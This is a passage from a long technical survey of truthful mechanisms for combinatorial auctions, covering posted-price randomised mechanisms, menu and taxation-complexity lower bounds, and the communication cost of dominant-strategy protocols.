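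The seller does not know the supporting prices. Assadi and Singla, in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, describe a simple solution, which is to draw one random power of 2 and use it as the price of every item. By a more general version of the argument above, the items whose supporting prices are between two and four times this price contribute at least a quarter of their total supporting prices. If all supporting prices lie between 1 and 1,024, eleven powers of 2 cover every case, and the ratio is at most 44. In general, the ratio is of order log m if the supporting prices vary by at most a polynomial factor.

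### From log² m to log log m

Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira's randomised mechanism of 2006 had a ratio of order log² m for XOS bidders. Dobzinski reduced this to log m · log log m in 2007, and Krysta and Vöcking to log m in 2012. In *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (2016), Dobzinski reduced it to order √log m, using trial auctions to narrow the range of plausible prices for each item before guessing one.

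Assadi and Singla reached an approximation ratio of (log log m)³ in 2019, in the conference paper *Exponentially Improved Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*. *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (2019), the full version, remarks that a finer analysis saves another factor of log log log m. Their mechanism refines the prices in about log log m rounds, each with a few trial auctions at different prices. If the bidders arrive in random order, an auction either achieves high welfare or sells almost everything. When welfare is low, a sale therefore suggests that the item's supporting price is at least as high as the price charged. For example, with 16 possible price levels and four trials per round, the first round narrows an item's price to four levels and the second to one.

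To keep this truthful, Assadi and Singla divide the bidders at random into groups and let each group take part in only one round. A bidder's answers then affect only other people's prices. If the mechanism compared its auctions to find one with high welfare, bidders would have a reason to manipulate the comparison, so it chooses one auction at random and uses that outcome. This random choice accounts for one of the three factors of log log m.

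Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla improved the ratio for XOS bidders to (log log m)² in 2021. As of October 2026 the best figure is of order log log m, by Rubinstein and Singla. They look for prices at which each item sells about half the time, which makes it unnecessary to learn the supporting prices. Suppose an item has supporting price q and sells with probability s at price p. It earns sp in revenue on average, and with probability at least 1 − s it is still there for the bidder who should have it, who could gain q − p by buying it. The sum

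sp + (1 − s)(q − p)

is q/2 when s = ½, whatever p is. If p exceeds q, the revenue alone is more than q/2.

This calculation treats the valuations as independent random draws. For worst-case valuations, Rubinstein and Singla put the bidders in random order, use about log log m groups to learn prices, and offer the remaining bidders one of the resulting price lists, chosen at random. With some probability the mechanism instead offers all the items as a single bundle, which protects it when a few items account for much of the welfare. No one yet knows whether any truthful mechanism achieves a constant ratio for XOS bidders.

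Progress for subadditive bidders has been slower, because their values do not always split into supporting prices. The best ratio was log m · log log m from 2007 until 2020, when *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, by Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla, reduced it to (log log m)³. This is still the best known ratio, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (2026). If the seller knows the distributions that valuations are drawn from, fixed item prices give a ratio of order log log m for subadditive bidders and 2 for XOS bidders.

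For comparison, Qiu gives √(m/log m) as the order of the best deterministic ratio for all these classes. Universal truthfulness requires nothing more of the bidders than deterministic truthfulness does, so the seller carries all the risk. The ratios are averages over the coin flips, and an unlucky price list or choice of auction can waste most of the welfare in a single auction. Rerunning the auction after a bad result would distort the bidders' incentives. A seller of spectrum licences may hold such an auction only once a decade, so good and bad luck have little chance to average out.

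## Other deterministic truthful mechanisms

If no other truthful mechanisms existed, the limits on maximal-in-range mechanisms would apply to every truthful mechanism. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that no others exist when preferences are unrestricted. If a truthful mechanism can produce at least three outcomes, and each participant may attach any value to each of them, then it is an affine maximiser, the version of a maximal-in-range mechanism with weights and bonuses. (Roberts allows weights of zero, so the mechanism may ignore some participants.) The theorem fails with only two outcomes, because a majority vote is truthful but ignores how strongly people feel.

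Auctions fall outside Roberts' theorem because bidders care only about their own items. Suppose a seller offers a television to Red for 5 and, if Red declines, to Green for 5. Neither has a reason to lie, but no affine maximiser behaves like this. Red gets the television whenever she values it above 5, but an affine maximiser with any positive weight on Green's value would give it to Green if that value were high enough. A weight of zero fails too, because Green's value affects the outcome when Red declines. Under Roberts' assumptions, Red might also mind who else wins. If she valued the television at 4 but would suffer a loss of 3 if Green got it, she would do better to claim a value of 6 and buy it at a loss of 1.

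In 2003 Ron Lavi, Ahuva Mu'alem and Noam Nisan proved a version of the theorem for combinatorial auctions. It needs extra conditions. Qiu and Weinberg count four and call them natural. One is that a bidder can win any set by bidding enough for it, which excludes the sale of the television. The most restrictive is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which lets the mechanism switch from one allocation to another only if some bidder's difference in value between the two has changed. Under these conditions, a truthful mechanism is an affine maximiser, at least when all values are high enough.

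With two bidders and a seller who must sell every item, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds automatically. One bidder's share determines the other's, so any two different allocations give both bidders different sets. As *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* notes, truthful auctions of identical items that always sell everything must therefore use VCG payments. They cannot achieve an approximation ratio below 2 without communication of order m.

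### Prices that rise with each sale

Truthful mechanisms outside the VCG family are easy to construct, but most of them guarantee little. For example, if a seller fixes prices in advance and every bidder's values are slightly below the prices, nothing sells. In 2003, Yair Bartal, Rica Gonen and Noam Nisan found a better way to use prices when the seller has k copies of each item and each bidder wants at most one copy of each.

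Suppose the seller knows V, the highest value that any bidder places on any set. Each of the m items starts at a price of V/(2km), and its price rises by a factor of r = (2km)^(1/k) whenever a copy sells. The bidders arrive one at a time and buy their favourite sets at the current prices. Once all k copies of an item have sold, its price is V, so no bidder gains by asking for another copy.

Let W be the welfare and P the sum of the final prices, counting each item once. The prices paid for an item form a geometric series, so the revenue is (P − V/(2k))/(r − 1), and W is at least as large. Each bidder also does at least as well as she would by buying her share of an optimal allocation at the final prices. That allocation uses at most k copies of each item, so W ≥ optimum − kP. Combining the two inequalities gives

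optimum ≤ W · (1 + k(r − 1)) + V/2.

Since V is at most the optimum, the ratio is at most 2 + 2k(r − 1). For a fixed k, this bound is of order m^(1/k). With a thousand items and ten copies of each, the bound is about 36. Bartal, Gonen and Nisan also handle sellers who do not know V, but with a larger ratio.

The limit of m^(1−ε) that Daniely and colleagues proved for efficiently searched ranges also holds with any constant number of copies of each item. The mechanism with rising prices therefore guarantees a better approximation than any such range in this setting, as the greedy mechanism does for single-minded bidders.

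For a single copy of each item and richer valuations, the known exceptions are less useful. Dobzinski and Nisan constructed "triage" auctions of identical items, which are truthful and come arbitrarily close to the optimum but are not affine maximisers. They need exponential communication, which is already enough for ordinary VCG to find the exact optimum. They matter because any classification of truthful auctions with good ratios has to include them. For two bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan classified those that are "scalable", meaning that the allocation stays the same if everyone switches from dollars to cents. No such auction beats a ratio of 2 with communication polynomial in log m.

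### When everyone shares the outcome

Truthful mechanisms were easier to classify for combinatorial public projects, in which the designer chooses exactly k of m items for everybody to share. For example, a council might choose k of m possible library sites. With submodular valuations, a greedy algorithm achieves a ratio of e/(e−1), or about 1.58, if people report their valuations honestly.

In 2008 Christos Papadimitriou, Michael Schapira and Yaron Singer proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time truthful mechanism for this problem achieves an approximation ratio of m^(1/2−ε). They first use an argument like Roberts' to show that all truthful mechanisms are affine maximisers, which works because everyone has a value for every possible choice. They then use shattering to show that polynomial-time affine maximisers have a poor approximation ratio.

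The classification in the first step no longer applies if the designer may choose fewer than k items. Choosing fewer has no benefit when the true valuations are known, since extra items never reduce anyone's value, but allowing it might make new truthful mechanisms possible. Ruling them out requires a method that does not begin by classifying every mechanism.

### The menu one bidder faces

Dobzinski found such a method, which he calls direct hardness. It relies on the taxation principle, which holds for every truthful mechanism. When the valuations of all bidders except Red are fixed, each set of items has a price for Red that does not depend on her report, and the mechanism must give her a set that maximises her value minus the price. If two reports won her the same set at different prices, she would always use the one with the lower price. If the mechanism did not give her the best set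 for her at these prices, she would change her report to get it. The sets she can win, with their prices, are called her menu.

*An Impossibility Result* shows that a good approximation ratio forces some bidder to face a huge menu, and that finding the best purchase in it takes too many value queries. There are n submodular bidders, and the proof runs as follows:

1. *Some menu is large.* Each bidder values each item at 1 with probability 1/n and at 1/m³ otherwise. The optimal welfare is then usually a constant fraction of m. But any set fixed in advance contains few items that a given bidder wants, and if every menu is small, there is an auction in which all the large sets on the menus are disappointing at once. The welfare is then at most about 4m/n. A ratio of n/10 therefore requires a menu with on the order of e^(m/n²)/n² sets.
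2. *Many sets on it look alike.* Sort these sets by size and by price, in steps of 1/m⁵. There are only polynomially many classes, so one class is still exponentially large if n is below m^(1/2−ε). Let k be the size of its sets. Any larger set on the menu that contains one of them costs at least 1/m³ more, since otherwise Red would have bought the larger one in step 1.
3. *One of them is special.* Give Red a new valuation, in which her first k − 1 items are worth a huge amount t each. She values one secret set from the class at kt, and all the other sets in the class at kt − 1/m⁴. Larger sets that contain a member of the class are also worth kt. All remaining sets fall short of kt by more than any saving in price could make up.

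The secret set is Red's best purchase. Any other set in its class would save her less than 1/m⁵ in price but is worth 1/m⁴ less to her, and the larger sets cost 1/m³ more. The mechanism must therefore give her exactly this set. But a value query reveals the secret set only if it is for that set, so in the worst case the mechanism has to query almost every set in the class. With a million items and 50 bidders, achieving a ratio of 5 takes more than 10^120 value queries.

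If the mechanism gave Red another set from the class, welfare would fall by only 1/m⁴, out of a total of at least kt. That loss would be negligible for an algorithm that did not have to be truthful. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring that Red get her best purchase, so the argument applies to truthful mechanisms whatever payments they use.

The same method applies to public projects in which the designer may choose fewer items than the limit, even with a single bidder. If the limit is √m items and the bidder wants each item with probability 1/√m, some permitted set usually contains at least √m/2 wanted items. Any fixed permitted set contains at most one on average, so the menu must again be exponentially large.

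These proofs depend on value queries, because a bidder who could see the menu would name her favourite set. When bidders instead submit short descriptions of their valuations, the secret set can be the solution to a computationally hard problem. If the menu shatters many items for Red, her choice of these items can encode any true-or-false assignment to the variables of a logical formula, and her valuation can reward assignments that satisfy the formula. The mechanism must then solve an NP-hard problem to find her best purchase.

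Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, gave the first computational hardness results of this kind. They showed that for some submodular valuations with short descriptions, even mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation cannot achieve a ratio of n^γ, for some constant γ > 0, unless NP is contained in P/poly. Daniely and colleagues found an extreme gap for valuations with complements. For any ε > 0, there is a class of these valuations, with short descriptions, for which a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of m^ε with honest bidders, but no polynomial-time deterministic truthful mechanism achieves m^(1−ε) unless NP is contained in P/poly.

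Qiu and Weinberg sharpened the bounds for deterministic mechanisms to order m/log m for general valuations and √(m/log m) for submodular ones, under a stronger assumption about how long hard problems take to solve. Their maximal-in-range mechanisms achieve both ratios. Therefore, no deterministic truthful mechanism can improve on maximal-in-range mechanisms by more than a constant factor if the auctioneer uses polynomially many value queries or works from short descriptions in polynomial time.

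### Counting menus

If bidders can send any messages they like, a bidder can easily find her favourite set in a known menu, so the difficulty must lie in telling her which menu she faces. Dobzinski (2016), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, measures this difficulty by the mechanism's *taxation complexity*, the logarithm of the largest number of different menus that any one bidder might face. He proves that for general or subadditive valuations, the taxation complexity is at most the number of bits of communication the mechanism needs. For XOS valuations it is at most about m times that number, and for submodular valuations the bound is also multiplied by the number of distinct prices on the menus.

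A slightly weaker form for general valuations has a short proof. Suppose every set has a finite price on every menu, which must be true if the mechanism guarantees any finite ratio. We extend the protocol by one final bit, with which Red announces whether her gain is positive. For each menu M that Red might face, consider the auction in which the others' valuations produce M and Red's value for every set equals its price in M. Red gains nothing in this auction, so her last bit is 0.

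Suppose two different menus, M and M′, led to the same sequence of messages. As in the earlier proofs about communication, swapping the other bidders' valuations between these two auctions must leave the messages unchanged. But some set has different prices in the two menus, say a higher one in M. When Red's values equal the prices in M and she faces M′, she can buy this set for less than it is worth to her, so her last bit is 1, a contradiction. Each menu therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and b + 1 bits allow at most 2^(b+1) sequences.

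The proof treats a menu as a possible valuation, so it needs a rich class of valuations and fails for gross substitutes. With two bidders, ordinary VCG charges Red the amount by which Green's value falls when Red takes a set, so each of Green's valuations produces a different menu. The number of gross substitutes valuations is doubly exponential in m, so the taxation complexity is exponential. VCG still needs only polynomial communication for this class, because its protocol finds Red's best purchase without revealing the whole menu.

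In general auctions, such shortcuts save little communication. Dobzinski proves that if a mechanism is truthful for general valuations, the other bidders can work out Red's entire menu with communication polynomial in m, n and the communication of the mechanism itself. So to prove that no truthful mechanism achieves a given ratio with polynomial communication, it is enough to show that any truthful mechanism with that ratio has menus that take exponentially many bits to learn.

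### The first gaps for unrestricted communication

Dobzinski's theory implies that if a truthful mechanism for two XOS bidders achieves some approximation ratio with polynomial communication, so does a *simultaneous* protocol, in which each bidder sends a single message of polynomial length without hearing from the other. The simultaneous protocol assumes that bidders are honest, so researchers could look for a gap between what truthful mechanisms achieve and what is possible with honest bidders by studying simultaneous protocols.

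The gap was hard to find. *On Simultaneous Two-player Combinatorial Auctions* (2017) showed that two XOS bidders who simultaneously send one message each cannot estimate the optimal welfare as well as two who can exchange messages back and forth. This does not settle how good an allocation they can find, and the paper also gave simultaneous protocols that find better allocations than selling all the items as one bundle.

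*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) proved that no deterministic simultaneous protocol for two XOS bidders achieves a ratio below 240/179, or about 1.341, without exponential communication. Honest bidders who can respond to each other's messages achieve 4/3. The difference is about half a per cent, but this was the first proof that requiring truthfulness worsens the achievable ratio in this model. The bound holds even if each bidder has a list of sets and values what she receives by the largest number of items it shares with any set on the list. For these bidders, a randomised simultaneous protocol achieves 4/3 on average, so the gap depends on the mechanism being deterministic.

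This method cannot reach three XOS bidders. The best ratio for three honest bidders is 27/19, or about 1.42, and a simultaneous protocol for two already achieves 32/23, or about 1.39. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, instead studied the menus directly and obtained larger gaps by letting some bidders be single-minded:

| Bidders | Best ratio if honest | Lower bound if truthful | Selling one bundle |
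|---|---|---|---|
| Two, XOS | 1.333 | 1.341 | 2 |
| Two, each XOS or single-minded | 1.333 | 1.618 | 2 |
| Three, each subadditive or single-minded | 2 | 2.732 | 3 |

The last lower bound, 1 + √3, comes from a dilemma about a single price. Suppose two subadditive bidders can get a welfare of c between them, and a single-minded bidder faces a price of p for the set S that she wants. Two things can go wrong:

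- Her value is just above p, so she buys S, and the items left over turn out to be almost worthless to the other two. The welfare is about p, when it could have been c.
- Her value is just below p, so she buys nothing, although the other two could have reached c without S. The optimum is about c + p, but finding an allocation worth more than c/2 to two subadditive bidders takes exponential communication.

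The ratio is therefore at least the larger of c/p and 2(c + p)/c. Raising the price reduces the first and increases the second. Both equal 1 + √3 when p is about 0.366c.

This is only the intuition, because if everyone knew which set S the single-minded bidder wanted, the other two could easily find out whether they needed it. The proof hides S among exponentially many possible sets, so a mechanism with a better ratio would need price lists that take exponential communication to learn.

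The gap extends to any number of bidders up to order log m, because a protocol with honest bidders can try every way of choosing the winners among the single-minded bidders. With more bidders the gap disappears, because many single-minded bidders make the problem harder even when everyone is honest, as Qiu and colleagues proved in December 2025. The best ratio rises from 2 to 3 for subadditive bidders, which is above 2.732, and from 1.58 to 2 for XOS bidders.

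The construction for XOS bidders arranges the items in a grid. Each XOS bidder wants items from one row and has a very long list of small groups of columns, any of which would satisfy her. Each single-minded bidder wants one complete column. If some group of columns is on every XOS bidder's list, they can all use it and leave almost every other column intact, so both kinds of bidder get nearly all they want. But finding that group takes exponential communication. The single-minded bidders can state their wishes in full, but their presence forces the XOS bidders to agree on columns, which they would not otherwise need to do.

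A larger bound for truthful mechanisms could restore the gap for many bidders.

### Are restricted ranges the best possible?

Some researchers conjecture that maximal-in-range mechanisms achieve the best approximation ratios, up to constant factors, of all deterministic truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication. Ron and colleagues call this plausible. As stated, the conjecture can hold only for auctions with one copy of each item and rich classes of valuations, because mechanisms with rising prices achieve better ratios than maximal-in-range mechanisms when there are several copies.

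No better mechanism has appeared within those bounds, which supports the claim. For general valuations, Qiu lists four properties of the best known mechanism: it is maximal in range, uses only value queries, runs in polynomial time and is truthful under the stronger dominant-strategy requirement. A mechanism with any one of these properties can achieve a ratio of order m/log m at best, so a better mechanism would have to lack all four.

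Dobzinski offers a further reason, which he calls a wild speculation. Requiring truthfulness may add a lot of difficulty exactly when a mechanism has to reveal whole menus, as it does for general valuations, and little when it can avoid this, as it can for gross substitutes.

For general and subadditive valuations, the only known lower bounds on all deterministic truthful mechanisms are those that already apply when bidders are honest. Ron and colleagues doubt that a complete classification of truthful auctions is feasible, because bizarre ones exist. The triage auctions show that some of these have excellent approximation ratios, and nobody has proved that all such auctions need exponential communication.

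The randomised mechanisms with posted prices also limit how anyone could prove the conjecture. Each is a mixture of deterministic truthful mechanisms, so for any probability distribution over auctions, at least one of these does as well on average as the mixture. For XOS bidders, such mixtures achieve ratios of order (log log m)² or better, so no single distribution can be hard for every deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication. The proofs against restricted ranges and value queries both start from a single distribution, the random additive auctions. A proof of the conjecture for XOS or submodular bidders would have to choose a hard auction for each mechanism separately.

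## Protocols in which truthfulness must be a dominant strategy

In a one-round mechanism, bidders report without hearing from each other, so their reports are always consistent with some valuations. In a protocol with several rounds, a bidder can react to earlier messages in ways that are consistent with no valuation. The usual definition of truthfulness does not cover such reactions. If honesty must be the best strategy even against them, no deterministic protocol for general valuations can outperform optimising over the best restricted range by more than a constant factor.

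### Replies that punish honesty

Suppose Alice and Bob compete for one item in a second-price auction, and Bob hears Alice's bid before making his own. In an example from *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022), Alice values the item at 10, and Bob plans to bid 9 if she bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If Alice bids honestly, she wins and pays 9, for a gain of 1. If she bids 11, she wins and pays nothing, for a gain of 10. If Bob does not want the item, the plan costs him nothing, because he loses the auction either way.

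Honesty is still an ex-post equilibrium in this auction. If Bob bids his true value, whatever it is, Alice can do no better than to bid hers. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because Bob has possible plans to which it is not her best response.

VCG has the same weakness if the auctioneer questions the bidders in turn, even when their valuations are gross substitutes. Suppose there are two identical licences. Alice values one at 10 and a second at 4 more, while Bob values one at 6 and a second at 1 more. Each should get one licence, and Alice should pay 1, the amount that a second licence would add for Bob. But if Bob hears Alice's answers first, he can claim that a second licence would add 5 for him if she says it would add 4 for her, and 0 if she says 3. Each still gets one licence, but Alice pays 5 if she is honest and nothing if she says 3. Bob loses nothing by doing this, because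 his own payment depends only on her answers.

The auctioneer can prevent such replies by asking every question at once. The restricted-range mechanisms for bundles, partitions, matchings and buckets can all work this way, so they are dominant-strategy protocols. If the auctioneer instead searches a range over several rounds, and repeats the search to compute VCG payments, truthful bidding is in general only an ex-post equilibrium.

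Dobzinski and colleagues note that almost all known deterministic truthful mechanisms for combinatorial auctions choose from a restricted range in a single round. They name one exception, Bartal, Gonen and Nisan's mechanism with rising prices for sellers with several copies of each item. It cannot work in dominant strategies if everyone sees all the messages, but it can if bidders send theirs privately to the auctioneer. (The simple version, in which the seller already knows the highest value, avoids the problem because each bidder acts only once, at prices she cannot affect.)

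### The price of stronger protection

Having all bidders reveal their complete valuations at the same time makes any truthful protocol dominant-strategy, but it may take exponentially more communication. For two bidders with general valuations, Dobzinski found a way to convert a truthful protocol that uses c bits into a dominant-strategy one that uses at most 3c + 2m bits. Once both bidders' menus are fixed, neither can raise the other's prices in response to what she hears.

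The conversion works only for two bidders with a rich class of valuations. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, had already constructed an artificial two-player problem in which dominant strategies require exponentially more communication than an ex-post equilibrium. Dobzinski and colleagues found a problem with the same exponential gap for three bidders with general valuations, so the low-communication conversion does not extend beyond two bidders.

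They also proved an exponential gap for gross substitutes, the class for which VCG is practical. Even with two bidders, a dominant-strategy protocol that always finds the best allocation needs exponential communication. The proof repeatedly uses a rule about prices. Suppose Alice has sent her first message, and Bob could still win the same set of items after either of two replies. The price of that set must then be the same after both replies. Otherwise Alice could make the price higher after Bob's truthful reply than after the other, and Bob would sometimes do better to reply untruthfully.

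Let M be the set of all items, and suppose Alice is the first to send a message that depends on her valuation. For almost every set S, Dobzinski and colleagues find two valuations of Bob's for which the optimal allocation gives S to Alice and the rest to him. The two valuations differ only in how much he values an item that Alice wins anyway. That value affects her price, so by the rule, applied to her, Bob's first message must differ between the two valuations. But then the rule also applies to Bob, and Alice's first message must fix his price for the items outside S. This price is almost exactly

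v_A(M) − v_A(S),

where v_A is Alice's valuation, so anyone who knows v_A(M) can work out v_A(S). The same is true for all these sets, so Alice's first message has to reveal nearly her whole valuation. The number of gross substitutes valuations is doubly exponential in m, so this message must be exponentially long.

The same argument applies to identical items when each further item adds less value. Two bidders can find the optimum in an ex-post equilibrium with communication polynomial in log m, but dominant strategies require order m log m bits. A restricted range, however, can come close to the optimum with much less communication. The auctioneer divides the items into bundles of about εm/n² and asks for all values at once. The proof rounds shares up, as for the mechanism with ratio 2, but the bidder with the largest share now gives up at most a fraction ε of her items and, because of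 diminishing returns, at most a fraction ε of her value. The approximation ratio is therefore at most 1/(1 − ε), and the number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/ε. For ten bidders and ε = 0.1, about a thousand bundles are enough.

### Lower bounds on the approximation ratio

For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues proved that deterministic dominant-strategy protocols with polynomial communication cannot achieve a ratio of m^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. A randomised dominant-strategy protocol achieves order √m, so their result was the first proof that randomisation helps when truthfulness must be a dominant strategy. They left open how well such protocols can approximate the optimum for gross substitutes.

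In October 2026 Qiu answered this question and sharpened the bound for general valuations. His results cover deterministic dominant-strategy protocols with at most 2^γ bits of communication, in which honest bidders never lose money and the auctioneer never pays bidders. The best ratio is

- exactly of order m/γ for general valuations,
- at least of order (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations, and
- at least of order (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross substitutes.

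The bound for general valuations is tight because Qiu and Weinberg's many-partitions mechanism, a dominant-strategy protocol, achieves it. The table shows what is known for polynomial communication. All entries except the exact ratio of 1 are orders of magnitude.

| Valuations | Best known deterministic, ex-post | Best known deterministic, dominant-strategy | Lower bound, deterministic dominant-strategy | Randomised dominant-strategy |
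|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | m/log m | m/log m | m/log m | √m |
| XOS | √(m/log m) | √(m/log m) | (m/log m)^(1/5) | (log log m)² |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | √(m/log m) | (m/log m)^(1/7) | (log log m)² |

For gross substitutes, the stronger requirement therefore raises the best deterministic ratio from 1 to at least a power of m. However, the proof has large constants. For gross substitutes, it rules out a ratio of (m/γ)^(1/7)/800, which exceeds 1 only if m/γ is above about 2 × 10²⁰.

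### Hidden special bidders

Qiu's proof, like that of Dobzinski and colleagues, begins with an auction that is hard in one round but would be easy in two if everyone were honest. The bidders form groups of η. Each group has a private set of α items, and all groups share a common pool. Each group has 2^γ candidate sets, made up of items from its private set and the pool. For each candidate set, one randomly chosen member of the group values it highly.

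One of the candidates is the private set. Only the group's special bidder wants it, but she cannot tell which set on her list is the private one. With general valuations, any two of the other candidates overlap, even across groups, so at most one bidder can be satisfied with such a set. Nearly all the welfare must therefore come from giving each private set to its group's special bidder.

This would be simple with two rounds. The bidders would say which items they care about, the auctioneer would announce the private sets, and each special bidder would identify herself. In one round, the auctioneer can find the private sets but does not know who wants them, and the bidders cannot fit their exponentially long lists in short messages. The auctioneer can do little better than guess among the η members of each group, so the ratio is of order η.

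The size of η depends on the class of valuations. A bidder with a general valuation may have no use for part of a set, so α can be of order γ and η of order m/γ. With XOS valuations, part of a set also has value. All η members of a group might profit from small overlaps, so two candidates may share at most about α/η² items. To limit the welfare the pool contributes, each group's candidates come from only m/η items, and two random sets of α items then share about α²η/m. This average overlap has to be of order γ so that none of the 2^γ candidates shares many more items than average. Setting α/η² and α²η/m both equal to γ gives η⁵ = m/γ, hence the exponent 1/5. For gross substitutes, Qiu uses a construction of matroids by Balcan and Harvey that needs about α³/γ² items per group instead of α²/γ, and the same calculation gives η⁷ = m/γ.

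### From many rounds to one

Dominant-strategy protocols can benefit from a second round. In an example by Dobzinski and colleagues, Alice can win items only from one half of the set and Bob only from the other. Alice's value for one of Bob's items determines a pair of items from which he may choose, and his value for one of hers determines a pair for her. They announce these two values and then make their choices, which takes order log m bits. Neither can gain by lying, because each announcement affects only what the other bidder can win. In one round, they would need order m log m bits, since neither would know which pair to compare.

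But for the auction with hidden special bidders, Qiu shows that a good dominant-strategy protocol would give a good one-round algorithm. For general valuations, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Almost everyone must commit at once.* Consider the first round in which some bidder's message, say Alice's, depends on her valuation. Suppose Bob's message in that round does not reveal whether getting all the items is worth a little or a huge amount to him. He can then wait for Alice's message and claim the huge value only if she sends a particular one. For some valuation of Alice's, the honest message would leave her with nothing while another would win her a valuable set cheaply. To prevent this, Bob's message must change at some point as his value for the complete set rises. The same is true of every bidder except Alice.
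2. *Short messages leave much open.* Before the protocol starts, each bidder secretly doubles her value for a few randomly chosen sets on her list. A special bidder's first message is too short to rule out doubling for more than a small fraction of her sets. It is therefore almost certainly a message that she might also have sent if the private set had been worth double.
3. *The special bidder must have a guarantee.* Suppose the private set is normally worth 1 to her, and the protocol gives it to her. Honest bidders never lose money, so she pays at most 1. If the set were worth 2, she could behave in the same way and gain at least 1, so honesty must bring her at least that much too. By step 1, a tiny change in her value for the complete set would change her first message. If the others could respond to the original message in a way that left her with less, they could do so only after that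 message, and she would do better to send the other one. Her original message must therefore guarantee her a high value, whatever the others do in later rounds.
4. *The auctioneer can skip the later rounds.* For each bidder, the auctioneer finds the valuation that fits her first message and guarantees her the most. The auctioneer then simulates the rest of the protocol with these valuations and gives each private set to a member of its group, with probabilities proportional to the values they receive in the simulation.

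Each bidder sends only one message, and the ratio worsens by at most a constant factor. Any such one-round algorithm requires exponentially long messages, so the original protocol must also use exponential communication.

Dobzinski and colleagues used a similar reduction, but scaled each valuation by exponentially many powers of 2 and found one scale at which many bidders had to reveal something. In their auction, every useful set had the same value, so guaranteeing a bidder any positive gain meant guaranteeing the full value. With XOS or gross substitutes valuations, a bidder might be guaranteed only a small part of the value. Qiu's secret doubling forces the guarantee to be comparable to the full value. For these classes, he also replaces the complete set in step 1 with an extra item that everyone wants.

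### Two bidders

These auctions need many bidders. With two bidders, selling all the items as one bundle already gives a ratio of 2. Qiu asks how much better a randomised protocol can do if it must be a random choice among deterministic dominant-strategy protocols.

For two submodular bidders, he achieves a ratio of (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, with polynomial communication. The protocol works as follows:

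1. Give each item to Alice with probability 0.382 or to Bob with probability 0.382, and otherwise set it aside.
2. Ask both bidders how much each item set aside would add to what they already have.
3. Offer each of these items to the bidder with the higher answer, at a price equal to the lower answer.
4. Let each bidder buy her favourite set from the items offered to her.

The bidders answer simultaneously in step 2, so neither can base an answer on the other's. A higher answer can only bring Alice offers of items that cost at least as much as they would add to her value on their own. By submodularity, they add no more when she buys them together with others, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

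Without the initial gifts, the auction can fail badly. Suppose Alice wants only one of the m items, and values any of them at 1.01, while Bob values every item at 1. Alice has the right to buy every item at a price of 1. She buys one and the rest go unsold, although Bob values them all. With the gifts, Alice almost certainly has an item already when m is large, so further items add nothing for her. Bob receives about 38 per cent of the items as gifts and buys the 24 per cent set aside for sale at a price of zero. The welfare is about 0.618m, compared with an optimum of about m.

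Random gifts alone guarantee a ratio of only 2, but they do better when values are far from additive, which is when the auction does worst. The probabilities balance the two effects. Before this result, nobody knew whether any truthful protocol with polynomial communication, even a randomised one, could achieve a ratio better than 2 for two submodular bidders. The question remains open for XOS bidders, and for submodular bidders if the protocol must be deterministic.

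Qiu also proves that no such randomised protocol can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The proof uses weighted matroid-rank valuations, a subclass of gross substitutes in which a set is worth the highest total weight of any independent subset. For two bidders with these valuations, achieving a ratio of 1.0001 requires exponential communication, although VCG finds the exact optimum in an ex-post equilibrium with polynomial communication.

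The proof builds on a bound for one-round algorithms, which cannot beat a ratio of 16/15 even without weights. Alice's valuation encodes an exponentially long string of bits, Bob's picks out one position, and a good allocation depends on the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know which bit matters, so she cannot give the auctioneer enough information in a short message. The argument about punishing replies extends the bound to protocols with more rounds, with a smaller constant. According to Qiu, the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro largely generated this extension after he gave it the one-round bound. Qiu also found a one-round algorithm with a ratio of about 1.297 for two bidders with unweighted matroid-rank valuations, improving on the earlier 4/3.

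### Four properties that each force the same limit

Qiu lists four limits for general valuations. A deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication cannot beat a ratio of order m/log m if it is maximal in range, uses only value queries, runs in polynomial time, or is truthful in dominant strategies. The running-time limit depends on a complexity assumption, and the dominant-strategy limit depends on the conditions about payments.

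A mechanism that lacked all four properties would need several rounds, because any ex-post equilibrium in a one-round protocol is also a dominant-strategy equilibrium. Bidders would also have to trust each other not to punish honest answers, unless the auctioneer sometimes paid bidders or made honest ones lose money. These requirements do not rule out such a mechanism.

For submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders, each of the other three properties forces a ratio of √(m/γ), up to logarithmic factors, but the known lower bounds for dominant-strategy protocols are much weaker. Better constructions of hard auctions might raise these bounds, but the same method cannot raise them to √(m/γ). The method turns protocols into one-round algorithms, and one-round algorithms for honest subadditive bidders achieve a ratio of about m^(1/3), so it cannot prove a lower bound above roughly that ratio.
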